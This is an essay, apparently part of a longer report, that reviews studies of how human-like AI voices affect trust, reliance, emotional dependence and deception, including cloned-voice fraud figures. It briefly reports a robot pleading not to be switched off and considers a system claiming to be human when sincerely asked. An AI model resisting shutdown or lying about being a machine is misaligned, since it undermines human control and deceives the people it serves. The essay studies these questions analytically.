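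A robot in the room can make people hesitate to switch it off. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, had 85 people, mostly students, spend about ten minutes with a humanoid robot that an experimenter secretly controlled. They drew up a weekly schedule with it, played a question-and-answer game, and could then choose whether to switch it off. The robot objected to being switched off with about half of them. People were more likely to leave it on if it objected, and 13 of the 43 who heard the objection did so.

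This experiment varied the robot's words but not its voice or body, so it can't show that either mattered. A written plea in a chat window might have worked just as well. Participants also lost nothing by leaving the robot on. They believed they were helping to test a new algorithm, and some may have taken the request as part of the test.

Participants hesitated longest when the robot had been businesslike before it objected. Horstmann and colleagues had expected them to hesitate longest with a sociable robot, and they suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the impression people had formed of the businesslike one. If so, some of the hesitation came from surprise rather than concern for the robot.

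They also describe another team's experiment, modeled on the work of the psychologist Stanley Milgram, in which researchers told participants to give a robot stronger and stronger electric shocks whenever it made a mistake. All of them went up to the maximum, compared with 40 percent in the corresponding Milgram experiment, in which people believed they were shocking a man. Participants were uncomfortable and felt compassion for the robot, as if it could suffer, but they seem to have acted on the knowledge that it was a machine.

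An avatar adds a face to a voice, but not a physical body. In Albrecht and colleagues' experiment, the talking portrait gave people the most vivid sense of their future selves. It scored 1.08 points above the control, compared with 0.88 for voice and 0.86 for text, but the differences among the three could be due to chance. They also cite research in which avatars with the participant's own face seemed more uncanny than either a voice alone or avatars with a stranger's face. A face can therefore make it more noticeable that a speaker is artificial, as well as making the speaker seem more human.

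*An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) describes a tool that could separate the effect of the face from that of the voice. The tool animates an avatar using the audio from a commercial voice assistant, so researchers can present the same service with or without a face. According to the paper, a more human-like voice does not necessarily change how people feel or behave. It cites a four-week trial in which text and two voice modes did not differ significantly in their effect on loneliness.

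### When voice adds an effect

A voice has its clearest effect when it sounds human and people have to infer who or what produced the words. When they already know that they are dealing with a machine, a synthetic voice makes it seem slightly more human and makes its answers seem slightly more accurate. A lifelike voice makes the machine seem more human than a dated one does. A voice seems to add little trust when people can see that the machine has done its job, and it may reduce their sense of partnership if the machine's words do not match its actions.

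These effects bear on different senses of awareness, and some bear on none of them directly.

| Measure | Source | Sense of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Guess about who wrote the words | Schroeder and Epley | Recognition |
| Rating of how human-like the machine seems | Cohn and colleagues; Haresamudram and colleagues | None directly, since a user can rate a voice as lifelike while knowing and remembering what it is |
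| Rated accuracy and intention to check | Cohn and colleagues | Application, but only as stated opinion |
| Topics of conversation | Albrecht and colleagues | Application, if users reveal things unwisely |
| Felt bond | Fernandes and Sardinha | None directly, since people can feel close to something they know is a machine |
| Leaving a robot switched on | Horstmann and colleagues | Application, but in a choice with no cost |

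None of these experiments measured attention. A user may give a high rating for human-likeness because she is thinking about how well a machine can now imitate a person, so the rating does not necessarily mean she is no longer aware that she is talking to one.

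## Whether a human-like voice leads people to rely too much

*Trust*, as most experiments measure it, is what people report about a system, such as how credible it seems. *Reliance* is what they do, such as changing an answer because the system gave a different one. The two don't always match, since a listener can rate a voice as trustworthy but ignore its advice, or follow a voice she would rate poorly because she has nothing better to go on. Reliance becomes *overreliance* when the advice is wrong or the dependence harmful, and the user had reason to be more careful. For example, a student relies too much on a voice tutor if she drops a correct answer because the tutor sounds confident. Deferring to the tutor would have helped her if her answer had been wrong and the tutor's right.

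### Why following more advice can be an improvement

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made decisions with AI advice that was right 75 percent of the time. Some saw only the overall advice. Others also saw separate advice for each type of data the AI had used, along with explanations. The reported rates work out as follows for every 100 decisions.

| | Overall advice only | With details and explanations |
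|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (out of 75) | 51 | 58 |
| Wrong advice followed (out of 25) | 14 | 16 |
| Good decisions (right advice followed or wrong advice rejected) | 62 | 67 |

People who saw the details followed more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong. They were hardly better at telling the two apart, but they made more good decisions because most of the advice was right. If the AI had been right only 25 times in 100, and people had followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, the details would have lowered the number of good decisions from 50 to 46.

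A voice that makes people follow more advice could help or harm them, depending on how good the advice is. To show overreliance, an experiment has to include advice the researchers know is wrong.

### Relying on a machine without hearing it

People can rely too much on a machine even when it has no voice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with a language model by text. The model always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful model 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded them 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the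 helpful one.

The participants knew that their adviser was an AI, so they could have made these errors without mistaking it for a person. In another of the experiments, participants followed AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent. The AI may simply have argued better than the human advisers, who were other participants. Some people may also have followed the AI because they thought a machine was more likely to know the answer, in which case remembering that it was a machine would have made them rely on it more.

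A spoken assistant could therefore mislead people about as often as a written one, for the same reasons, without the voice being to blame.

### A second opinion in two voices

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, tested whether people follow advice more readily when a human-like voice gives it. They had 81 participants read short descriptions of patients' symptoms, choose one of three diagnoses and rate their confidence. Participants then heard an AI recommend a diagnosis, which agreed with their choice in half of the 648 trials and contradicted it in the rest. They then chose again.

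Each participant heard two synthetic voices. One was expressive, with audible breaths and hesitations. The researchers made the other flatter by lowering its pitch and slowing it slightly. Both gave the same reasons for each diagnosis.

Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7 percent of trials when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2 percent when it agreed. The researchers detected no difference between the voices in how often participants changed their diagnosis, how confident they were or how long they took to decide.

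They interpret the results as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports one's existing beliefs. The gap between 45.7 and 1.2 percent is weak evidence of that, because someone whose choice has been endorsed has no reason to change it. The confidence ratings are better evidence, because agreement raised confidence by 0.96 points on a seven-point scale, while contradiction lowered it by only 0.36 among participants who kept their diagnosis.

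The finding about voice is uncertain. The study's 95 percent interval for how much the voice changed the AI's effect on choices runs from about a third to 39 times, mainly because people almost never changed their diagnosis when the AI agreed with them. The trials in which the AI contradicted them are more informative. The statistical model's coefficients imply that a typical participant switched about 45 percent of the time after hearing the human-like voice and 42 percent after the machine-like one. With 162 such trials for each voice, the study could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points.

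The study also can't show how often people relied too much, because the researchers did not score whether diagnoses were correct. They are not medical professionals and wrote the cases from an artificially generated dataset. Someone who switched may have moved from a wrong diagnosis to a right one. The sample was not representative either. Sixteen participants joined at a live event for a slice of pizza, the researchers recruited the rest through their personal networks, and 85 percent of participants were under 35.

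Participants knew that both voices were AI and rated both as fairly artificial, so the experiment compared a warmer machine voice with a colder one. A voice that could pass for a person might have had more effect. Participants still rated the human-like voice as more trustworthy, but they did not follow it detectably more often, which suggests that trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a similar result for panels of AI advisers, whose human-like presentation had no significant effect on people's reliance or accuracy.

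The simplest explanation is that participants listened to the AI's reasons. They had no medical training and were only moderately confident at first, so it was sensible to take a second opinion seriously. They may have trusted the AI more than it deserved, but nothing in the results suggests that they forgot it was a machine.

### Choosing a meal

A better voice did seem to influence people's choices when they had less to reason about. Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva (2024), in *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making*, asked 101 people to choose the more appealing of two meals, four times. For 73 of them, an older synthetic voice described one meal in each pair and a newer, more natural one described the other. These participants tended to choose the meals the newer voices described. Yet of seven possible influences on their choices, participants rated the presentation by voice lowest on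 average.

The statistical evidence is weaker than reported. The main test seems to count each participant twice, once by how many choices favored the newer voice and once by how many went against it, though the first number determines the second. Counting each person once would raise the probability of getting a result at least this uneven by chance from 3 percent to about 7 percent. The older voice also spoke at 100 words a minute, compared with 150 and 180 for the newer ones, and a separate group found it harder to understand. Participants may have preferred the meals presented in a voice they could understand more easily.

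If the effect is real, these people underestimated how much the voice influenced them, but they may still have remembered that it was a machine. Similarly, a diner might order a dish because the menu is elegantly printed, without noticing that influence or forgetting that she is reading a menu. Reminding listeners that a voice is synthetic would not necessarily make them aware that it is influencing them.

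The choices also involved no overreliance, since neither meal was wrong. The risk would arise if a company gave the best voice to its most profitable product, or an unpleasant voice to the option to cancel a subscription. Dubiel and colleagues warn that voice could become a "dark pattern", a design that steers users against their own interests.

Differences in design may explain why these results differ from those of the diagnosis study. Here, people compared two meals, each presented in a different voice, and had little besides their own taste to guide them. In the diagnosis study, participants heard one recommendation per trial, with reasons. A pleasant voice may sway a choice between equally good options but have little effect when the listener has an argument to weigh.

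In *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*, Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025) found that people were less likely to grant permissions when a system asked for them by voice. The researchers link this to the mental effort of dealing with spoken requests, so people may have refused because the requests were harder to process rather than out of caution. Changing how fast the voice said "Accept" and "Decline" made people more likely to accept, though the researchers could control this effect less well than they had predicted.

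### Persuasion by voice and text

*Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues, 2025) compared synthetic speech with writing by having 212 people interact with an agent that recommended a camera. One version of the agent spoke with intonation that fitted what the user already knew, much as a salesperson might stress a feature the customer had not heard about. This version produced a more favorable attitude toward the brand than the text version did. The researchers attribute this to the voice seeming more human-like and the recommendation more personal.

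The explanation is uncertain because people who already like a recommendation may rate everything about it more highly. Liking a brand isn't the same as relying on the agent, and the study does not show that anyone bought the wrong camera. Even if Voorveld and colleagues are right, the customer could have been fully aware that she was talking to a machine. She might have liked the recommendation because the agent seemed to keep track of what she knew, which software can do.

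The result fits Cohn and colleagues' finding that people rated answers as slightly more accurate when a synthetic voice read them aloud. But some forms of human-sounding speech are more persuasive than others. *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found no single best AI voice across 123,946 chatbot calls.

### Credibility and security

Two universities have publicized research that seems to show more directly that people forget they are talking to a machine. In *How far should we trust the voice of AI?* (2025), the London School of Economics reports that Anuschka Schmitt and colleagues there concluded that people overestimate what a system can do when its voice is lifelike. Schmitt says that people tend to find a polished, human-sounding speaker credible "even if we know the voice belongs to a machine".

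On this account, users still know they are talking to a machine but fail to apply that knowledge, as when a student defers to a tutoring program that sounds confident. A user could also believe something false about software, for example that any system able to talk so well must be able to check its facts. She would need to know how often the system is wrong, because a reminder that it is a machine would not correct that belief.

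Schmitt bases this conclusion on a review of earlier research and real-world uses, not a new experiment. The review identifies a plausible risk but can't establish how much a lifelike voice adds to it. Participants in the diagnosis study rated the two voices as equally competent, although they found the human-like one warmer and more trustworthy.

KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026) reports on a University of Kansas survey of 277 voice assistant users. Those who found their assistant more human-like tended to enjoy it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Andrew Chen, one of the researchers, says that users of a friendlier or more attractive system tend to trust it and "forget about the security risk".

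The survey did not measure forgetting. A user who rates a risk as low may have considered it and decided the convenience was worth it. Causation could also run the other way, since someone who worries about being recorded will probably enjoy the device less. Even a user who underestimates the risk relies on the assistant too much only if she does something unwise with it, such as reading out a password.

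An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. In *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, Voorveld and Araujo gave 180 people a recommendation from a virtual assistant, either as text on a phone, as speech from a phone or as speech from a smart speaker. The smart-speaker group was the most concerned about security. Both findings can be true, because a speaker that listens in the living room may make people think about recordings, while a charming voice may make those recordings seem less worrying. If so, the device itself partly reminds people that they are talking to a machine, and the same voice in a phone app would lack that reminder.

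### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Overreliance can also be emotional. A user may come to need a chatbot's company, neglect friends for it or feel distressed without it. This concern was still hypothetical in 2024, when OpenAI warned that GPT-4o's audio might heighten anthropomorphism. The company and the MIT Media Lab then tested the concern in a randomized trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

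In the trial, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and were asked to spend at least five minutes a day on it. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Within each group, a third chose their own topics, a third discussed personal topics and a third discussed impersonal ones. The neutral voice was professional and even in tone. The engaging voice was more expressive, and its instructions also made the content of its replies more emotional.

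The researchers compared the arms at the end of the trial, adjusting for participants' initial scores and the time they spent with the chatbot. A negative number in the table means a lower (better) score than in the text arm.

| Arm | Minutes per day | Loneliness (scale 1–4) | Emotional dependence (1–5) | Problematic use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | – | – | – |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
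| Engaging voice | 6.16 | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |

For the same amount of use, both voices were associated with slightly less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than text. The engaging voice produced the least dependence, the opposite of what we would expect if a lifelike voice caused dependence by making people forget they were talking to a machine. But the differences are small. Participants also began with an average dependence score of about 1.45, close to the bottom of the scale, so most had little dependence to reduce.

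Adjusting for time means comparing voice users with text users who spent as long with the chatbot, which leaves out any harm the voice does by keeping people talking. People in the voice arms did spend longer with it, perhaps because of the voice. Each standard deviation of extra daily use went with a dependence score 0.10 points higher, about as large as the engaging voice's advantage. If longer use causes dependence, the voice users' extra time would cancel some of that advantage. The researchers also had to estimate how long people spent typing, which makes the comparison at equal use less exact.

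The favorable results for voice weakened among heavier users. In the neutral-voice arm, longer use was associated with a greater drop in socializing and a greater rise in problematic use than in the text arm. This worse pattern appeared with the plainer voice, so it is hard to explain by people forgetting that they were talking to a machine. Even the heaviest user in the trial averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to an assistant for hours.

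Fang and colleagues did not assign people to light or heavy use, so people who became lonelier during the month may have used the chatbot more as a result. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether any of the three versions was better or worse than not using one. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study. If people who disliked one version were more likely to drop out, the groups would no longer be comparable.

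The chatbot's words may have mattered as much as its voice. In automated ratings, 47 percent of its messages in the text arm counted as empathetic, compared with 43 percent for the engaging voice and 29 percent for the neutral one. The neutral voice also failed more often than the engaging one to offer support. Fang and colleagues suggest that the text version's greater emotional engagement may explain its users' greater dependence. The three versions therefore differed somewhat in what they said, as well as in how they delivered it.

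Text users also revealed more about themselves. Fang and colleagues suggest that this is because typing is more private, especially in public places. Someone on a bus might type about a divorce that she would not discuss aloud. She would be holding back because of the other passengers, so we could not infer from her caution whether she was aware that she was talking to a machine.

### Depending on a machine knowingly

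The researchers did not measure what participants had in mind as they talked. They found that people who thought the chatbot was affected by their emotions tended to be slightly more dependent on it, and that people who trusted it more were also more dependent. They asked about these beliefs only at the end, so the dependence could have come first. If the belief about emotions came first, it would be a mistake about what the machine can feel rather than a lapse of attention.

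A user can also become dependent without mistaking the chatbot for a person. She may turn to it every evening because it is always available and she can return to the same subject as often as she likes, which are real advantages of software. The habit could still harm her if she stopped calling her friends, but making the voice more robotic might not help, because the voice isn't why she depends on the chatbot.

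Lost awareness would be a better explanation if a user acted for reasons that make sense only when talking to a person. She might, for example, keep a conversation going because she felt it would be rude to leave. To test this, researchers could ask users why they are still talking and see whether they stop after thinking about the answer.

### Emotional conversations outside the trial

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection, in 398,707 ChatGPT conversations. These users chose for themselves when to speak and when to type, and most of the cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text ones. But in the trial, text conversations were more emotional.

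The most likely reason is that users choose the format to suit the conversation. Someone who wants a spreadsheet formula will type, but someone who wants company may prefer to talk. Random assignment removes this difference, so the trial is better evidence of what voice causes. A company that wants to find users at risk would learn more from the data on ordinary use, which better show where emotional conversations happen.

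Conversations in the older Standard Voice Mode, which read written replies aloud, contained slightly more of these emotional cues on average than conversations in the more lifelike Advanced Voice Mode. Phang and colleagues note, as a possible reason, that Advanced Voice Mode was new and users may not have been used to it yet.

Phang and colleagues also compared very heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode with a random sample of its users. Heavy users' conversations contained more emotional cues, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of them. In a survey with 4,076 responses, heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of each group did. They also reported slightly more distress at changes to ChatGPT's voice or personality.

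An average over all users could hide serious harm to this small group. But the comparison doesn't show that voice made them heavy users, because the researchers selected them for how much they used it. Calling ChatGPT a friend is also no better evidence of what they thought it was than calling Alexa "she".

### What a score for emotional reliance measures

OpenAI now tests its voice models for emotional reliance before release. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the company's safety report for its full-duplex models, gives scores for two sets of prompts, and higher is better. On prompts from real voice conversations, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82, down from its predecessor's 0.88, though the drop could be due to chance. On synthetic prompts, which OpenAI designed to cover difficult cases, the score rose from 0.72 to 0.91. The smaller model for free users stayed at 0.78 on the real prompts and rose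 from 0.72 to 0.89 on the synthetic ones.

These scores measure how often the model gives a safe reply to a difficult prompt, not how many users become dependent on it. OpenAI built the tests from cases that its older models handled badly, and notes that the results do not reflect how often the model replies safely in ordinary use.

Results on the synthetic prompts suggest that training improved the model's replies to clear-cut cases. Results on the real prompts are less reassuring, since these often include longer histories, ambiguous situations and users who keep pushing for an unsafe answer. OpenAI chose prompts that were hard for the older model, which should have favored the new one, but the new one did not score better.

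The test with real prompts also provides little evidence about the voice itself. OpenAI transcribed the users' speech, generated the model's response and assessed it for safety. A reply that suggests calling a friend could score well even if the model's tender tone kept the user talking to it. GPT-Live differs most from the older system in its timing and small listening noises, and these might encourage dependence without changing the transcript.

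Repeating the four-week trial with GPT-Live would measure how GPT-Live affects users. The groups would need the same instructions about what to say, so that only the form of the conversation differed. Researchers could also limit the daily minutes of use for randomly chosen participants, which would help show whether heavy use makes people dependent or dependent people use it more.

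## When a human-like voice is deceptive

A voice assistant can sigh or hesitate, although it has no lungs and no reason to be nervous. Most users know this. Whether the sounds still deceive them depends on what counts as deception, which writers on robot ethics disagree about.

### What deception requires

Philosophers have traditionally defined deception as intentionally giving someone a false belief. This definition is hard to apply to machines because people disagree about whether a machine can intend anything. Even if nobody at Block planned for its voice model, Dessa, to talk about being worn out from work, a listener could come away believing that a tired employee was speaking.

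Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that deception does not require intent. They focus on the person deceived, and point out that people and animals can form false beliefs without anyone intending it. In their view, deception by a robot is wrong when it harms individuals or society.

*Robot Betrayal* (Danaher, 2020) defines deception by the signal a robot sends. A robot deceives when it uses words, behavior or appearance in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to them, and this serves a further purpose, either the robot's own or that of a third party such as its maker. Danaher is writing about machines with bodies, but the definition does not require a body. Taken literally, it does not require anyone to believe the signal either.

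These definitions do not distinguish a misleading voice from one that has deceived someone. A voice is *misleading* if it tends to give listeners in a given setting a false belief, but it has *deceived* a particular listener only if she ends up with one. A forged banknote, for example, is misleading even if the cashier spots it. Intention then matters mainly for deciding whom to blame.

### False statements, apparent feelings and hidden capacities

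Danaher also sorts deceptive signals by what they are about. *External state deception* concerns the world outside the machine, as when a travel assistant falsely says that only one room is left. He sees nothing special about this, since the same rules apply to people. In *superficial state deception*, the machine appears to have a capacity or inner state that it lacks, such as sympathy. In *hidden state deception*, a signal conceals a capacity that the machine does have. His example is a robot that looks away from its user while a concealed camera keeps recording. A voice assistant could do something similar by saying goodbye while its microphone stays on. Danaher considers hidden state deception the most serious of the three and calls it a form of betrayal.

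A soft voice can raise both of the last two concerns. When a woman tells ChatGPT about her marriage, a sympathetic murmur may suggest a feeling that the machine lacks, but she is more likely to be harmed by forgetting that the app keeps a transcript. A company that chose the murmur to make her forget would be concealing something, and would be more to blame than one that chose it because people find it pleasant, even if she might forget in either case. Danaher recommends asking whose motives the signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Roxane falls in love with a handsome man whose letters someone else writes.

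Users may also help to create the illusion. The media scholar Simone Natale argues in *Deceitful Media* (2021) that much deception by talking machines is "banal", meaning mild, ordinary and useful to the person deceived. Someone who asks Siri for the forecast goes along with its name and voice because that makes talking easier, without believing it is a woman. This resembles pretense, except that the users Natale describes don't fully know what they are contributing. They only partly cooperate in an illusion that designers have built around their habits.

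"Deception" may be too strong a word when a human-like voice makes it easier for a user to get her forecast and she believes nothing false. *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena* (Coeckelbergh, 2017) compares speaking machines with stage magic. A magician's audience agrees to watch an illusion, but not to have an accomplice go through their coats during the show. The comparison suggests that banal deception stops being harmless when it hides something the user hasn't agreed to.

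### Whether a voice can deceive a user who knows what it is

Some critics make the bolder claim that a human-like voice deceives even users who know it is synthetic.

1. An expressive voice signals feeling.
2. The machine may feel nothing.
3. The signal moves the user, so that she warms to the machine, trusts it or keeps talking.
4. So the voice deceives her, even though she knows that it belongs to a machine.

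The first premise needs qualifying even when the speaker is a person. A trembling voice is good evidence of fear because few people can produce it at will. A receptionist's bright "Good morning!" is evidence of courtesy, and callers learn not to infer much about her mood from it. Users may learn to hear an assistant's bright tone the same way. Some human-like sounds also convey accurate information. In *Google Duplex* (2018), Google engineers Yaniv Leviathan and Yossi Matias described a system that made telephone calls and said "hmm" and "uh", partly to show that it was still processing.

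The second premise relates to a dispute about whether machines feel anything. Sherry Turkle, who has studied people's attachments to robots, writes that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". Danaher disagrees. He argues that behavior is the best evidence anyone has of the inner states of another person or a machine, though he does not claim that feelings are nothing more than behavior. He calls this view ethical behaviorism. If a robot acted completely and consistently as if it cared, its user would therefore have good reason to believe that it did, and its caring tone would not be deceptive.

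But behavior is weaker evidence of feeling when it comes from a system trained to reproduce that behavior. A model trained on recordings of people could produce a convincing sob whether or not it felt sad. Some current voices also do badly on Danaher's own test of consistency, because a developer can make them deliver the same sentence joyfully or mournfully by changing a tag. The argument can therefore use a more modest premise, that the voice would sound the same whether or not the machine felt anything. A listener who took the tone as evidence of feeling would then be reasoning badly, even if the machine did feel something.

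The third premise is a psychological claim, and ethicists have done little to test it. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies of human-like conversational agents in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*. They found that the literature dealt mainly with risks, including deception, and that little empirical work connected the effects on users to design advice. In the diagnosis experiment, people trusted a warmer voice more but did not detectably follow its advice more often.

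### A partner with the listener's own voice

*Digital Lyrebirds* (Schanke, Burtch and Ray, 2024), a set of experiments published in *Management Science*, provides better evidence that a voice can affect what people do. Participants telephoned a number and read out a consent statement, which gave the researchers enough speech to clone their voices. The participants then played a game for money with a partner that was really an AI.

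Eyal Zamir's review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes an experiment in which a participant could keep $1.25 or pass it to a partner. The partner could then take $3.50 and leave her with nothing, or roll a die that gave her a five-in-six chance of receiving $3.50. Passing the money on was the better bet if she thought the partner was at least 43 percent likely to roll. Before she decided, the partner asked for her trust, either in a random voice or in a clone of her own voice.

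Participants whose partner spoke in a clone of their own voice were significantly more likely to pass the money on. Half the participants knew their partner was an AI, while the rest believed it was another player, and the researchers found no evidence that knowing this weakened the clone's effect. They think the clone worked partly by making the partner seem similar to the listener. The effect was larger when the audio was clearer.

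In an earlier report from the project, *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust* (2022), Schanke, Burtch and Ray describe an experiment with 1,118 participants. The odds of trusting the partner were about 1.7 times as high with a clone as with a standard male voice. Trust was highest, at 89.5 percent, among participants who heard the clone and knew it came from an AI. But the clone did no better than a written message, so the same words could earn trust without any voice.

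The finding about disclosure is easy to overstate. In the earlier experiment the clones sounded rough, because the software had only telephone recordings to learn from, and Schanke and colleagues suspect that many participants recognized the machine without being told. If so, disclosure would have added little. Zamir also points out in Jotwell that participants were told only that the partner was a bot, not that it was imitating them. Knowing about the imitation might have made them more wary, since a likeness created by software is no reason to trust a partner. Their trust did them no harm, at least in the earlier experiment, because the partner always rolled the die.

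### Why moving a listener is not yet deceiving her

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not follow. Film music can move an audience without giving it a false belief. Similarly, a user may like a voice while believing that it is synthetic and that the machine may feel nothing. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whose work Danaher discusses, argue that emotional cues trigger reactions directly, without the user first reasoning about what the machine feels, so on their account the reactions don't require a false belief.

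A voice cue that influences users without giving them a false belief isn't deceptive, but it can still be harmful. Correcting users' beliefs won't stop such a cue from working, which is one possible reason disclosure made no visible difference in *Digital Lyrebirds*. A lender that used the cue to sell expensive loans might be manipulating its customers without deceiving them.

Actors and audiobook narrators also express feelings they may not have. Listeners don't feel cheated when a narrator sobs over a fictional death, because they chose the book and the grief is about a character. An assistant, however, can express concern about the user's own divorce, and its maker may profit if she keeps talking. A closer comparison is a flight attendant who smiles because the job requires it. Passengers mostly understand this. If a passenger did mistake the smile for personal affection, the airline would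 have encouraged the mistake, though not quite caused it.

Expressive speech also has uses unrelated to feeling. Stress shows which word matters in "take *two* tablets", and a rising tone marks a question, so banning expression would make assistants harder to understand. This justifies only sounds that would still be useful if listeners did not take them as signs of emotion. A designer could replace "hmm" with "still searching" and lose little, but replacing a sob would require a sentence like "I am sad", a claim the designer would have no good grounds for making.

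The argument therefore fails for a fully informed user, but many users know only that the voice is a machine's. A user might know this and still believe that the assistant is worried about her, or that it will keep what she says private. If the voice gave her a false belief of this kind, the voice was deceptive.

### From a breath to a stolen voice

Whether a human-like sound is misleading depends on the setting. If a user opens an app herself and hears the assistant take a breath before a long answer, she does not conclude that it really breathes, and the sound may prepare her for a long sentence. If the same assistant said "I was thinking about you this morning", it would be describing something that probably never happened.

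When a machine phones someone without disclosing that it is a machine, the sound of a breath in its voice suggests that a person is calling, even though the machine has said nothing false. Everyone assumes that a caller to a restaurant is human, so people don't mention it when they call. A lifelike machine that doesn't disclose what it is benefits from that assumption.

In May 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played developers recordings of such calls made by the company's Duplex system. In one, Duplex booked a haircut and answered "mm-hmm" when the salon's employee asked it to wait. In another, it telephoned a restaurant. Neither employee showed any sign of knowing that the caller was software. Critics objected that Google had built a machine to fool people, and within days the company promised that Duplex would identify itself. In demonstrations that summer, Duplex told whoever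 answered that it was Google's automated booking service and was recording the call.

Google therefore changed how Duplex's calls opened and could keep the "um." Its engineers had a fair reason for the hesitations, but it did not justify leaving the employee to guess whether the caller was a person. Google's promise would not have been enough without an announcement in each call, because even an employee who had heard of Duplex could have guessed wrong. Brian X. Chen and Cade Metz (2019) reported in the *New York Times* article *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* that people in call centers started about a quarter of Duplex's calls.

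The salon lost little, since it wanted a booking and got one. Sharkey and Sharkey hold that deception is wrong because of the harm it does, and on that view one such call is hardly wrong. The stronger objection is Gausen and colleagues' worry that many such calls would make people suspicious.

A system goes further when it says "No, I'm a real person" to someone who sincerely asks whether it is a machine. If a company wrote that answer into the system's instructions, the answer is deceptive on any of the definitions. If the model produced it because people in its training data talk that way, the traditional definition implies that nobody deceived the caller, although she has the same false belief. This is a good reason to judge a voice by its effect. The question has to be sincere, though, because a user who has asked the system to play a taxi driver may just want it to stay in character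 when they ask the driver whether he is human.

A clone of a relative's voice deceives the listener about which person is speaking. A mother who hears her son say he has crashed the car is unlikely to consider whether the caller is a machine. A skilled impressionist could deceive her in the same way, but few criminals have that skill, and cloning software lets anyone with a recording of the son imitate him. Knowing that such software exists will protect her only if she thinks of it during the call. *Digital Lyrebirds* provides no direct evidence about such calls, because its participants heard their own voices and risked only $1.25.

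### What the fraud figures count

Official statistics do not show how often criminals use cloned voices. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, about 2 percent of the total, with losses of $893 million, about 4 percent of all reported losses. The FBI has no comparable figures for 2023 or 2024, so the count does not yet show a trend.

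A complaint counts as "AI related" if it mentions AI. A victim who never suspected a synthetic voice has no reason to mention one, so the count leaves out many of the most successful deceptions. It may also include complaints from people who wrongly guessed that a scammer had used AI. At least 70 percent of the losses came from investment scams, in which criminals can use AI to write messages or fake a celebrity's endorsement without cloning the voice of anyone the victim knows.

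The closest figure for scams that clone a relative's voice covers "distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a loved one in trouble. Victims reported losing over $5 million to these, well under 1 percent of the AI-related total, though the FBI does not make clear whether every case involved a cloned voice. Criminals also clone voices to request payments from companies, so voice cloning may account for some of the $30 million that businesses lost to AI-related email scams.

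The FBI reports that investment scams of all kinds cost victims over $8 billion, while those with a reported link to AI cost $632 million. It concludes from this gap that many victims do not realize how much AI was involved. That may be true, but the gap would also exist if most of the scams had used no AI.

The FTC (2026), the American consumer protection agency, reports that people lost $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. The figure covers all imposter scams, including those carried out in a person's own voice or only in writing, so it cannot show how much of the rise is due to AI.

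Many victims never report a scam. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, compares $15.9 billion in reported losses with estimates of more than $500 billion a year. The true losses to scams that clone a relative's voice could therefore be many times $5 million. Applying the same ratio would be guesswork, though, because a parent who paid to rescue a child may be more or less willing to report the crime than someone who lost money to a romance scam.

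## How people act once told that the voice is a machine

An automated caller that says it is a machine gives listeners a chance to protect themselves. Researchers can also use the announcement to test awareness. If people who hear it act differently from people who don't, the second group cannot have been acting on the knowledge that the voice was a machine. A customer who answers an unexpected call may never have recognized the machine. Someone who opened a voice app already knows, so an announcement can only serve as a reminder. Most of the field experiments involve people who receive unexpected calls.

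### Selling a loan by telephone

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a person or a voice chatbot. The calls followed a tight script and offered an attractive loan renewal, according to Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* The human callers were either proficient or inexperienced salespeople. Some of the chatbot's customers learned at the start that the caller was a machine, some after the conversation, some after buying, and some not at all, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019).

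When customers were not told they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as well as proficient salespeople and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Purchases fell by more than 79.7 percent when customers were told before the conversation. The result held after the researchers accounted for unanswered calls and hang-ups.

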